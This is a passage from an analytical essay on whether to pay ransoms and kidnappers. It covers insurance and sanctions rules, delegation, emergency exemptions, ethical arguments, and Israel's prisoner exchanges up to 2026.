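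A ban on ransom insurance makes the target bear the whole demand. Colombia's Corte Constitucional upheld such a ban because it found that insurers acted for profit and couldn't claim necessity. In 2015 the United Kingdom made it a crime for insurers to reimburse ransom payments to terrorists. These rules are easier to enforce than a ban on payments by families, because regulators can inspect an insurer's books. But they only raise the target's cost of paying to d, the full demand. In the earlier example, the parents would lose $25 million on average by refusing, so they would still pay the full $1 million themselves if they could raise it.

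Under American sanctions law, the Treasury can fine anyone who pays a listed person or group, even if the payer didn't know who the recipient was. In its 2021 guidance on ransomware, the Treasury said it would normally deny requests for permission to pay, but would treat a prompt report to the police as a strong reason for leniency if a victim paid. That gives victims a reason to report, but it also lowers the penalty they expect for paying.

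A gang can avoid some of the effect of sanctions by hiding its identity. The security company Mandiant reported in 2022 that hackers linked to Evil Corp, a Russian group under American sanctions, had started using another gang's ransomware, probably to get around the sanctions. The Cabinet Office says Britain has sanctioned 63 Russian-speaking ransomware criminals since 2024. Sanctions make paying known criminals riskier, but a victim who doesn't recognise the gang may expect no penalty.

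American law on support for terrorism could also apply to ransoms. Some families of hostages held by Islamic State said officials had warned them that they could be prosecuted if they paid. In June 2015 the Obama administration said that the Justice Department had never prosecuted a family for paying a ransom and that families need not fear prosecution. The government kept its own policy of making no concessions. As in Colombia, the people most likely to pay no longer faced a penalty, but in the United States this happened without a court ruling.

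### Handing the decision to someone else

A target can also delegate the decision to an agent. Schelling's 1956 essay on bargaining describes two ways this can strengthen a commitment. The agent may have instructions that are hard to change and visible to the other side, or may have different incentives from the person they represent. An insurance company, for example, has more reason than a private driver to take a dispute to court, because how it settles one claim affects later ones.

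Refusing Alice pays off for Bob only if it prevents more than nine further demands, and, like the private driver, he faces too few later cases for that. Suppose he and 199 neighbours give a trustee control of their money and the job of keeping the group's total losses low. If paying Alice would lead to ten more demands of $1,000 across the group, the trustee should refuse, even though Bob would pay if he were deciding alone.

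The arrangement fails if Bob can dismiss the trustee, because once Alice's timer is running, Bob is about to lose everything he owns to protect his neighbours and will want his money back. Alice could also threaten the trustee directly, so the trustee needs to be harder to frighten than Bob.

Organisations can make payment harder by requiring several people to approve it. Suppose a company has five directors, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of voting to pay. A majority would approve payment 94 per cent of the time, but all five would do so only 33 per cent of the time. If Alice demanded $1,000 from this company, requiring unanimity would lower its chance of paying to just below the one-third she needs for the threat to be worthwhile.

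That calculation is optimistic, because directors see the same evidence and influence each other. If they always voted the same way, the chance of unanimous approval would be 80 per cent. They could also abolish the rule on the evening the demand arrives. An approval rule is more credible if an outsider must consent to any change, or if changing it takes longer than a threatener would wait.

Cutting off contact removes the need for anyone to refuse in person. North Carolina's ban on communication does this if officials obey it, and Colombia's Article 12 aimed at something similar by punishing people who helped to negotiate. But kidnappers and families can find other ways to communicate. In 1989 Casella's mother travelled to the part of Calabria where she thought the kidnappers were holding him and appealed to the local mothers for help. During another kidnapping, the entertainer Adriano Celentano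 addressed the kidnappers on a popular television programme.

Such appeals also put pressure on the government, which showed a weakness in using the state as the agent. The Italian state had different incentives from the families, but it wasn't indifferent to the hostages' fate. Barbieri and Mete describe how television coverage and electoral competition made kidnappings politically dangerous for the governing parties. In 1989 the mayors of 42 Calabrian towns resigned together in protest at the ministers' handling of the mafia. Barbieri and Mete conclude that the lives of at least the best-known victims mattered too much to the governing class for it to abandon its old channels. Even when the state controlled the family's money, kidnappers could still exploit the harm that a famous victim's death would do to politicians.

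Governments have also broken their commitments when only their own money was at stake. In June 2013, G8 leaders publicly rejected paying ransoms to terrorists. A New York Times investigation the following year estimated that al-Qaeda and its affiliates had collected at least $125 million in ransoms since 2008, mostly from European governments, which denied paying. The pledge carried no penalty for breaking it, and the governments that made it would have had to enforce it themselves.

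### Exemptions for emergencies

The strongest case for an exemption is an emergency in which refusing could kill someone. Computer Weekly gives the example of a hospital that can't access its patients' records and has to weigh obeying the law against the harm to those patients. But if such cases were exempt, attackers would know which victims to target.

Suppose a gang can disable a hospital's billing system at a cost of $50,000 or its intensive-care records at a cost of $100,000, and would demand $2 million either way. If the hospital would pay in both cases, the gang prefers to attack the billing system because it is cheaper. A ban on ransom payments that exempts cases where lives are at risk makes the billing attack worthless, but the gang can still earn $1.9 million by attacking intensive care, so the exemption gives it a reason to choose the more dangerous attack.

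Leaving the decision to an official doesn't solve the problem. If the gang thinks the hospital will get permission to pay with probability g, attacking intensive care is worthwhile when g × $2 million exceeds $100,000, or when g is above 5 per cent. To deter the gang, officials would have to turn down more than nineteen hospitals in every twenty, and every hospital would have reason to describe its case as an emergency. One bill in the Italian Senate would have let judges decide whether to freeze a family's assets instead of requiring them to do so. This would have allowed exceptions for hard cases, but it would also have given families a reason to plead with the judge and kidnappers a reason to make the families' situations more desperate.

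Kidnappers can deliberately create an emergency. A gang took the Italian businessman Giuseppe Soffiantini from his home in June 1997, and that October his kidnappers shot dead a police inspector who had taken a family friend's place at a supposed ransom handover. In January 1998 they sent a piece of Soffiantini's ear to a television journalist. The family then paid, reportedly with official permission, and the kidnappers released him in February. The permission may have saved his life, but other kidnappers could conclude that hurting a captive helps them get paid.

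A ban without exemptions avoids this incentive, but it doesn't help victims whose attackers ignored or misjudged the law. Suppose losing its intensive-care records would do a hospital and its patients $50 million worth of harm. By the break-even rule, refusing a $2 million demand is better than paying only if fewer than 4 per cent of would-be attackers go ahead anyway. That would be hard to achieve against gangs that choose targets by their software weaknesses and only later check whom they have attacked.

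A hospital can also reduce what it would lose by refusing. If it keeps working copies of its intensive-care records where attackers can't reach them, and can switch to them within an hour, that loss, x·H, may fall below the demand. The hospital would then refuse to pay for the encrypted records even without a ban, and would have no emergency to justify requesting an exemption. This works only against attacks that lock data, not against threats to publish it.

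## When the cost of refusal falls on other people

When a hospital refuses to pay a ransom for its records, its patients bear most of the harm, usually without being consulted. A hostage whose government won't pay is in the same position. Threatening other people is a natural response to someone who firmly refuses. Suppose Alice knows that Bob will never pay to save his own property. Threatening his property won't help her, so she gets a button that destroys $10,000 belonging to his sister Dana and demands $1,000 from Bob not to press it.

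If Bob makes an exception for Dana, his policy protects his own money and leads threateners to target her. If he makes no exception and Alice knows it, she has no reason to threaten either of them. But if Alice misjudges him, Dana loses $10,000 because of a policy Bob chose.

Alice would gain nothing by threatening Dana if Bob didn't care about Dana, so considerate people are the most vulnerable to this tactic. Bazargan, in *Moral Coercion*, imagines a villain who wants to kill an enemy and knows that you will shoot her if she tries. She grabs three children as shields, so you can stop her only by shooting through them. Governments can face similar pressure. In 2021 European leaders accused the Belarusian president, Alexander Lukashenko, of sending migrants to Poland's border to force concessions. The philosopher Giles Howdle calls this moral blackmail. He argues that Poland could be justified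 in refusing if giving in would lead to more such crises and more suffering overall, but he thinks it is far from obvious that giving in would have that effect.

A threatener can also go straight to the people who would suffer. In 2020 an extortionist who had patient records from Vastaamo, a Finnish chain of psychotherapy clinics, demanded a ransom from the company. When it didn't pay, he emailed its patients and demanded €200 from each to keep their therapy notes private.

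People who decide for others may weigh the harm badly. Bank tellers hand over cash readily because it belongs to the bank. A minister who refuses a ransom gets credit for firmness while the hostage risks death, so he may refuse too readily. If he worries more about television coverage of the hostage, he may pay too readily, because nobody yet knows who the next victims will be.

### Reasons to refuse for someone else

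In 2011 Somali pirates were holding a Danish couple and their three children. The philosopher Ole Martin Moen accepted that refusing a ransom would do people serious harm, but argued that paying would do more because it encouraged piracy. Peter Singer took the same view of Islamic State's hostages. In *The Ransom Dilemma*, published by Project Syndicate, he called refusal the only ethical policy because governments that pay save some of their citizens by putting others at greater risk.

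Ransoms also pay for weapons. In a 2012 speech at Chatham House, *Kidnapping for Ransom*, David Cohen, then a US Treasury official, said that kidnapping had become the most significant terrorist financing threat. The World Economic Forum's *Should governments ever pay ransoms?* (2014) argues that the money lets groups arm more militants, so paying probably leads to more deaths than it prevents. Keeping a ransom secret might avoid tempting other kidnappers, but it doesn't reduce the number of guns the money can buy.

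Another argument appeals to fairness. John Harsanyi suggested judging a rule by whether someone would choose it if they had an equal chance of being anyone it affects. Suppose one captive in ten dies when governments pay ransoms and six in ten die when governments refuse. If paying leads to 120 kidnappings, 12 captives die, so refusing reduces deaths only if it keeps kidnappings below 20. Someone who cared only about surviving, and didn't know whether they would be captured, would therefore choose refusal only if it prevented more than five kidnappings in six.

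The idea that a community should settle such rules in advance is very old. The Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law from around 200 CE, forbids ransoming captives for more than their value. The Talmud discusses whether the rule's purpose is to save the community money or to avoid encouraging kidnappers.

One reason to prefer the earlier judgement comes from a war reporter writing in The New York Review of Books, who doesn't think policy should follow the wishes of the least objective people. He admits that he would want to pay if kidnappers took a colleague, just as he might favour the death penalty if someone killed his family. He belongs to the group most at risk, and believes large payments to terrorists have been disastrous for it.

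### The claims of the person held

Most people feel a stronger duty to someone they can identify than to an unknown future victim, even though that victim will also have a name and a family. MercatorNet's *Is it ethical to pay ransoms?* observes that we spend millions to rescue one sailor in the Southern Ocean but are reluctant to pay for safer railway crossings. It suggests that abandoning an identified person does more damage to our respect for human life. But it also points out that refusing to rescue the sailor protects nobody, whereas refusing a ransom is supposed to protect other people.

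A government may have special duties to its own citizens. The Conversation's *Paying ransom for hostages is sometimes the right thing to do* argues from Thomas Hobbes's view that governments exist to preserve their subjects' lives to a presumption in favour of paying. Claire Finkelstein, a legal philosopher, suggests that American hostages may have a right to all reasonably effective means of rescue, especially where American policy has helped create the hostility that endangers them. These duties are a good reason to spend public money on a hostage, but a weaker reason to expose other citizens to kidnapping, because the government has the same duties to them. Parents have no such duties to strangers' children, which may explain why a father can be right to pay a ransom that his government would be right to refuse.

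A further objection is that refusing uses the hostage to send a message. Blake's *Paying for hostages' release involves moral risks* presents this as part of a Kantian case for paying, since Kant held that we must never treat people merely as means. A defender of refusal can answer that the policy doesn't depend on the hostage's death, because it would deter kidnappers just as well if they released her without payment. This answer is sound as long as kidnappers already believe the government won't pay. But if the government relies on her death to convince them, because a hostage who comes home might have been ransomed in secret, her death becomes part of how the policy works.

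All this matters only if refusing deters kidnappers. Dutton (2016), in *Funding Terrorism*, describes the case of Edwin Dyer, a British tourist whom an al-Qaeda affiliate killed in 2009 after Britain refused its demands. The group had freed German and Swiss captives, reportedly for ransom. An article in The Spectator notes that kidnappers in places where such groups operate seize Westerners first and find out their nationality later. If so, Britain's policy would have given Dyer little protection against capture while making his release less likely. RUSI's *Closing the Gap* argues that when some countries pay and others refuse, ransoms rise and citizens of every country face more danger.

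### Responsibility for what kidnappers do

In *Kidnapped* (Howard, 2017), Jeffrey Howard, a philosopher at University College London, argues that a state's duty to protect its citizens from murder obliges it to pay ransoms unless something outweighs that obligation. He thinks the risk of encouraging further kidnappings doesn't outweigh it. He takes more seriously the objection that a state that pays becomes complicit in the injustices its money funds, and he concludes that paying is wrong unless the state can offset its contribution to those injustices.

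A government that pays a group a $5 million ransom might also spend enough on protecting the group's likely victims to offset the harm that the money makes possible. Those victims are often local people, not citizens of the state that paid, and a government's special duty to its own citizens does not entitle it to fund attacks on people elsewhere.

Bernard Williams's *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973) helps explain why Howard might treat the two objections differently. In Williams's best-known example, a traveller, Jim, meets a captain who is about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one himself. Utilitarians think Jim should obviously accept. Williams thought this ignored the difference between what Jim does and what the captain does. He rejected the view that we are just as responsible for what we fail to prevent as for what we bring about.

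On Williams's view, if Bob refuses and Alice ruins Dana, it is misleading to say that Bob ruined her. But the same point also defends governments that pay ransoms, because future kidnappers will be acting on their own decisions too. So Williams's distinction doesn't by itself settle whether to refuse or pay. It does suggest that handing money to killers is closer to doing harm oneself than giving other people an incentive to kidnap is. It also doesn't make consequences irrelevant, since Williams thought Jim probably should shoot.

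In a related argument about police entrapment, Howard holds that we have a duty not to make it foreseeably more likely that someone else will act wrongly. Paying a ransom seems to breach that duty because it tempts other kidnappers. *Against Jeffrey Howard on Entrapment* accepts that we must respect other people's moral capacities but denies that this creates such a duty. That dispute isn't about ransoms, but rejecting the duty would remove one reason to blame a state that pays.

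### Did the hostages agree?

A hostage who agreed in advance to a policy of refusal seems to have less to complain about. A few people have agreed to such a policy. Rabbi Meir of Rothenburg, whom the German king imprisoned in 1286, died in captivity seven years later. According to a later tradition, he had forbidden his community to pay the enormous ransom because paying would encourage the imprisonment of other rabbis.

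Most hostages have made no such choice. A newspaper could ask its reporters to sign an agreement before it sends them abroad, and a diplomat can turn down a dangerous post. But children and tourists usually haven't agreed to anything. Patients give a hospital their records because they need treatment, and that doesn't mean they consent to having them published. A parent can't make that choice for an adult child either.

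The fairness argument replaces actual consent with the consent people would have given. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Someone who would have agreed to a bet yesterday doesn't owe money today if nobody offered it to her. Defenders can reply that the argument is only meant to show that a rule is reasonable. But then the hostage has no promise to keep, and she can still question whether the rule was fair to her.

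A refusal policy may be unfair because people face very different risks. Suppose it halves the number of reporters kidnapped each year from twelve to six. At the death rates used earlier, an average of 3.6 reporters die instead of 1.2. If the unpaid ransoms would have funded attacks that killed five people at home, the policy saves 2.6 lives overall. A person with an equal chance of being anyone would choose it. The reporters might reasonably reject it, because more of them would die to make everyone else safer.

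In Israel, many people think soldiers have the opposite agreement with the state. In *A question of cost*, Levi (2021) quotes the researcher Yoram Schweitzer, who says exchanges uphold the values that allow mothers to send their children to battle, knowing the country will do everything possible to bring them back. Most Israeli soldiers are conscripts, so they can't avoid the risk by staying home. If the state let them believe it would bargain for them, refusing would betray their trust, even if a different rule would have been better.

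Even real consent may not be binding if the policy doesn't deter threats. Suppose Dana agreed that Bob should never pay, because this would make threats less likely, and Alice has now threatened her anyway. If the policy did lower her risk, she got the benefit she was promised and has been unlucky, like someone whose house burns down after she sensibly chose cheaper insurance. But if kidnappers always ignored the policy, she got nothing in return for giving up her chance of rescue. Her consent rested on a mistake, and it would be harsh to hold her to it.

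### One death now against others later

Suppose a hostage will certainly die if her government refuses and will certainly live if it pays. Let v be the weight given to her death, f the number of deaths the ransom would fund, m the chance that a future captive dies, and w the harm of captivity itself as a fraction of a death. Refusing then does less harm if it prevents more than n later kidnappings, where

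n = (v − f) / (m + w)

| Weight of her death (v) | Deaths the ransom funds (f) | Future captives who die (m) | Weight of captivity (w) | Kidnappings that refusal must prevent (n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 0.05 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 0 | 10% | 0.05 | 13.3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 10% | 0.05 | 3.3 |

In the second row, one future captive in ten dies and only deaths count. It isn't enough there for future victims to outnumber the present one, because preventing nine kidnappings would spare nine people from captivity but save fewer than one life on average. If refusing made the hostage only 50 percentage points more likely to die, it would have to prevent five kidnappings.

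Several philosophers would object to this way of counting. John Taurek argued in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977) that we have no general duty to save the larger number, because nobody suffers the combined loss. Under T. M. Scanlon's theory, we compare people's complaints one at a time, so the misery of many captives couldn't add up to outweigh one person's death. The writer in *The Spectator* raises the same doubt about letting one hostage die to spare others the lesser harm of being kidnapped.

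These objections have less force if refusing prevents other deaths. Scanlon's method would still favour the hostage if each traveller could complain only about a small extra risk, but not if we compare her complaint with that of the person who will eventually die. People who believe in special duties can use the same calculation with a higher v. For a parent, v may be so large that no realistic number of future victims would justify refusing.

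### Israel's exchanges

Israel has officially opposed giving in to terrorism but has repeatedly exchanged prisoners for captives. Such exchanges can cause harm in a way that ransoms don't, because freed prisoners may commit further attacks themselves.

| Date | Captives returned to Israel | Prisoners released |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Three soldiers | 1,150 |
| 2004 | One civilian and the bodies of three soldiers | About 435 |
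| 2011 | One soldier, Gilad Shalit | 1,027 |
| November 2023 | About 80 Israelis | About 240 |
| January and February 2025 | 33 hostages, eight of them dead | 736, plus 1,167 detainees from Gaza |
| October 2025 | The last 20 living hostages | Nearly 2,000 |

Palestinian militants captured Shalit in a raid from Gaza in June 2006 and held him for more than five years. About 280 of the prisoners Israel released for him were serving life sentences. David Meidan, who negotiated for Israel, told Levi that 450 prisoners were for Hamas. Israel chose another 550 itself, mostly minor offenders, to avoid strengthening Hamas against its rival, the Palestinian Authority.

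The cabinet approved the deal by 26 votes to three. Uzi Landau, who voted against it, called it a huge victory for terror that would encourage more abductions. Bereaved families were divided. The Los Angeles Times article *Gilad Shalit release forces Israelis to choose between two ideals* (2011) describes victims' groups trying to block the releases in the Supreme Court, while a mother whose son was killed by a Palestinian sniper stood outside in support of the deal. Polls showed strong public support. Meidan later argued that refusing would have meant letting a soldier die in captivity. Daniel Friedmann, a former justice minister, asked whether it made sense to sacrifice many lives and Israel's deterrence for one soldier.

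The government knew many of the prisoners would return to violence. Yoram Cohen, the head of the Shin Bet security service, supported the deal, but The Algemeiner's *The Terrorists You Free Today Will Return to Murdering Jews* (2020) reports that he expected about 60 per cent to go back to terrorism and 12 per cent to return to prison. By 2017, Israel had rearrested 202 of them.

Later estimates vary mainly because they count different things. In January 2025 Ronen Bar, who by then headed the Shin Bet, told ministers that 82 per cent of the released prisoners had returned to terrorism. According to The Jerusalem Post, he added that 15 per cent of them had carried out or planned attacks. Ynet's *The prisoners' dilemma* quotes Lior Akerman, a former Shin Bet official, who says 12 per cent of released prisoners were involved in attacks. He says the higher figures include people who stay in touch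 with their group, take its money or spread its messages. If Bar meant 15 per cent of those who returned to terrorism, his figure also comes to about 12 per cent of everyone released.

Levi counts ten Israelis whom people freed in the deal killed or helped kill in the decade after it. Three were teenagers murdered in 2014 by kidnappers who got money from a man Israel had released and deported to Gaza. Schweitzer thinks others would most likely have carried out these attacks if the freed prisoners hadn't. If Shalit would certainly have died without the deal, then by a simple count of lives the exchange was worthwhile over that decade only if at least nine of the ten deaths would have happened anyway.

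Yahya Sinwar, the Hamas leader who organised the attack of 7 October 2023, was among the prisoners released for Shalit. Michigan Public's *Israel deported Palestinian prisoners to Egypt. Some Israelis question the practice* (2025) gives the Israeli government's figure of 1,144 Israelis killed in the attack. Nobody can say whether Hamas would have attacked without him, but if there was even a 1 per cent chance that it wouldn't have, releasing him added about 11 expected deaths. Israeli officials in 2011 couldn't have known this. Meidan recalled in 2021 that Sinwar was perhaps the first prisoner whose release the two sides agreed on, because he had murdered Palestinian collaborators and hadn't planned any of the big bombings.

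Sinwar's case is a better argument against releasing particular prisoners than against all exchanges. Israel refused to release Marwan Barghouti, a leader of Fatah, Hamas's rival, and still got Shalit back. Hamas might also have given way if Israel had insisted on keeping Sinwar, though he might have been harder to exclude because his brother helped organise Shalit's capture.

### Limits that Israel didn't adopt

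In 2008 the defence minister, Ehud Barak, asked a committee under the retired judge Meir Shamgar to propose rules for future negotiations. It reported in January 2012, after Shalit was home. The Jerusalem Post's *Panel recommends end to mass prisoner swaps* says the committee advised against large exchanges like his. The full report remains secret, and accounts of its details differ. One Ynet article says that under the committee's rules Israel would release at most one prisoner for a body, while Ynet's *New coordinator supports, while PM delays Shamgar report on captives* says it would exchange bodies only for bodies.

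Ministers heard the recommendations in June 2014 but never made a decision on them, according to the Israeli State Comptroller's *Prime Minister's Office Engagement with the Coordinator for Captives and Missing Persons* (2023). Meidan thought a fixed price list was impractical and compared it to a commander giving orders that he knows his soldiers can't follow. Someone familiar with the report told Levi that secrecy would help Israel in negotiations by hiding its red lines from Hamas. But kidnappers can't take account of red lines they don't know about, so keeping them secret removes most of their value as a deterrent.

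After the 2014 kidnapping, Israel did pass a narrower law that bars the release of certain people convicted of aggravated murder. Ynet's *Netanyahu urges new limits on prisoner release* reports that the law kept eight prisoners out of the wartime exchanges. Those exchanges went ahead without them, which suggests that a government can sometimes keep a narrow commitment under pressure that would make it abandon a broader one.

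Opponents of the October 2025 deal warned that Israel was repeating its mistakes. Israel Hayom's *This deal is a capitulation to terrorism, not a total victory* (2025) blamed prisoners freed in 1985 for much of the first Palestinian uprising and those freed in 2011 for the attack of 7 October. Ynet reports that 47 of the prisoners freed in early 2025 had already been released once, in the 2011 Shalit deal. But refusing could no longer prevent the capture of the hostages still in Gaza.

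It is too early to know how much violence the latest releases will cause. JNS's *37 terrorists released in 2023 hostage deal re-arrested or killed* (2025) counts 33 people rearrested and four killed within 13 months of the first wartime exchange, or about 15 per cent of the 240 released. Israel National News later put the total at about 40 out of roughly 700 people released to the West Bank and Jerusalem since 2023. Neither figure shows how many people the released prisoners harmed, and an arrest doesn't prove that someone was planning an attack.

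After the war, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said the exchanges would encourage further kidnappings, and the new head of the Shin Bet said the threat of abductions had risen. Ynet's *Coalition advances bill to curb prisoner swaps for hostages* describes a bill that would have allowed the release of no more than one prisoner for each living hostage and none for bodies. One official doubted that the public could bear such a limit. When a similar bill came up in early 2026, Netanyahu told his party to oppose it.

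That November, Tzvika Mor, whose son Eitan had been held hostage in Gaza for 738 days, filed another version on the day he took his seat in parliament. According to JNS's *Father of freed hostage files Knesset bill limiting terrorist releases* (2026), the bill would allow the release of one prisoner for each captive, or up to five in wartime, and would exclude anyone with "blood on their hands". Excluding those prisoners would remove much of what Hamas has bargained for. The limit on numbers could encourage larger kidnappings if kidnappers believed it, because a group that wanted a hundred prisoners would have a reason to take a hundred hostages.
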